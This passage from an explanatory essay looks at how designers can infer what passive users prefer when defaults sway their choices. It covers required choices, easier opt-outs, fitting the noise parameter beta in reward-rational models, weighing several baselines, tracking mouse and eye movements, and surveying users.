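| Fit the noise level | Practice tasks with a known goal | Which way the default pushed people |
| Consider several baselines | Less definite conclusions | Which baseline is right, without more varied data |
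| Track attention | Privacy | What people thought of what they saw |
| Ask | Interruptions | What people who don't answer want |

### Requiring a choice

A company can remove the default and make everyone choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial firm that had done this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The firm then replaced the form with a phone line, and employees who didn't call stayed out. The researchers compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998.

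Requiring an answer raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. After three months, employees who had to answer were saving at rates that the phone-line group would have taken 30 months to reach. On average, the required answers matched what people later chose in their own time, which suggests they weren't just hasty. So a new employee's failure to call was poor evidence that they didn't want a pension.

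Other parts of the plan changed at the same time, such as the option to borrow from the pension. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made joining more attractive, so the true effect of requiring a choice was probably larger than they measured.

Employees faced no penalty for ignoring the requirement, yet only about 5% failed to return the form, probably because it came with other forms that the law required. The firm treated that 5% as having declined, so a default still existed, although nobody had publicised it. Most systems that require a choice need a similar rule for people who don't answer, and should record their preferences as unknown.

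Requiring people to choose takes their time, may interrupt them at a bad moment, and can force them to decide things they don't understand. In the researchers' model, requiring a choice is best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default is better when people know less than whoever sets it. A household assistant couldn't require a decision about the heating every evening. A form with no default still lists its options in some order, so the order may need to vary to avoid the kind of bias that affects search results.

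### Making the default easier to leave

If a company can't make everyone choose, it can still reduce the number of passive users, for example with a one-click switch. Goldin and Reck use this kind of change as a "decision quality instrument" to estimate what the newly active users want. Unlike a random default, an easier switch doesn't make anyone's options worse.

Goldin and Reck suggest testing such a change where no option has an advantage, to check that it affects only who acts and not what they want. If a shorter privacy form alters people's answers even when neither answer is the default, it is probably changing what they want. People may also switch by accident when the controls are very easy to use, and the baseline has to allow for this.

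### Fitting the noise level

Reward-rational choice uses a number, β, to represent how reliably people pick the better option. Designers often set it to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue for measuring it for each kind instead, because people may find it easy to compare two robot movements and hard to demonstrate one. They give people a known goal, see how well the feedback serves that goal, and choose the β that best fits the feedback.

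Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth one point less than the alternative. With β = 1, the true reward function gives that mistake a probability of 27%, so the function remains a serious candidate. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and a single mistake almost rules out the true function. Setting β too low just makes the system learn more slowly.

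In a study of seven people who gave demonstrations using slippery controls, fitting β made the inferred rewards more accurate. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people already got nearly right. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the system could avoid relying on bad demonstrations.

In simulations, fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism about how likely good outcomes were. When there is a default, fitting β can make the inference worse. Suppose A is the default in the earlier example, and the company fits β by asking half of a test group to act as if they want A and the other half to act as if they want B. If people are as passive as usual, all of the first half end with A, but only 40% of the second half switch to B. Overall, 70% end with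 the right setting, so the company picks the β under which people choose the right setting 70% of the time.

Under that model, at most 70% of users should end up with A, even if all of them prefer it. The company sees 80%, so its best estimate is that everyone prefers A. If it had ignored noise, it would have estimated 80%, which is closer to the true 50%. The formula treats mistakes in both directions as equally likely, so β can't represent a pull towards one option. To represent that pull, the model would also need a penalty for opting out or a baseline that favours the default.

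### Considering several baselines

An observer who doesn't know the right baseline can give some probability to each of several and update them along with the preferences. The finding that 80% of users end with A fits many explanations:

| Passive users | Active users who prefer A | End with A if A is the default | End with A if B is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
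| 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

A system that considers all three explanations will not become sure that people like A, however many users keep it. It can also work out that a small trial with B as the default would be useful, because the explanations make different predictions about B. Without that trial, its conclusion depends on how plausible each explanation seemed beforehand.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) indirectly supports this approach. Its simulated demonstrators were still learning how a small grid world worked, and an observer had to pick the right reward function from 25. When the observer assumed that a learning demonstrator's behaviour was fixed, the probability it gave to the true reward barely rose above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning but had some details wrong, it usually did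 much better. For one demonstrator, the probability was at least 20% under most of the settings the observer could assume. Using roughly the right kind of model mattered more than getting its parameters right. But these demonstrators were not responding to defaults, and the observer still assumed one model at a time.

Giles and Chan also found that changes in behaviour can be more informative than settled behaviour. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. Someone's first press isn't evidence of which fruit they like. But if they get a banana and then try the other button, they probably wanted an apple. Similarly, what someone does just after they first experience a new default may be better evidence of their preferences than what they do in the months that follow.

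### Watching people who don't act

Mouse and eye movements may show whether someone who kept a default had looked at the alternatives. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements, and eye movements through ordinary webcams, while 59 online workers talked to language models. According to the paper, only 1–3% of chatbot users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a signal that needs no extra action could cover far more people.

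The researchers tried to predict which of two answers, shown side by side, a worker preferred. A model that used only the text was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. Training eight language models on these more accurate predictions improved their answers nearly three times as much as training on predictions from text alone.

The mouse was more useful than eye movements overall, partly because people have to move it to scroll through a long answer. For short answers, the cursor often wasn't where the person was looking, and eye movements were more useful.

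Position also affects these signals. The workers read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right, and looked at different parts of each. A system that treated longer reading time as a sign of liking could therefore mistake an effect of the layout for a preference, unless it varied which answer appeared on which side. The workers also had to state a preference before they could continue, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people who wouldn't choose unless they had to.

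A 64% success rate is too low to establish what any one person wants. For defaults, measuring attention may be more useful than measuring liking. But recording people's faces at home is a very intrusive way to do that, and logging when they open the heating app would provide some of the same information.

### Asking

The simplest way to find out what passive users want is to ask them. In the example with A as the default, 80% of users end with A. If the company asked a random sample of these users and all of them answered honestly, 62.5% would say they prefer A and 37.5% would say they prefer B. Adding in the users who had already switched to B gives the correct result, that 50% of all users prefer each option.

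People who ignore a default may also ignore a survey about it. If only those who like A reply, the survey will confirm the error. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, so asking a small random sample and following up with those who don't reply is probably better than constantly asking everyone.

To get an answer that its default hasn't influenced, the system also has to ask before setting that default. Someone who has lived with A for six months may have learned to like it, as some of Roshan's employees seem to have done with saving, or may never have found out what B is like.
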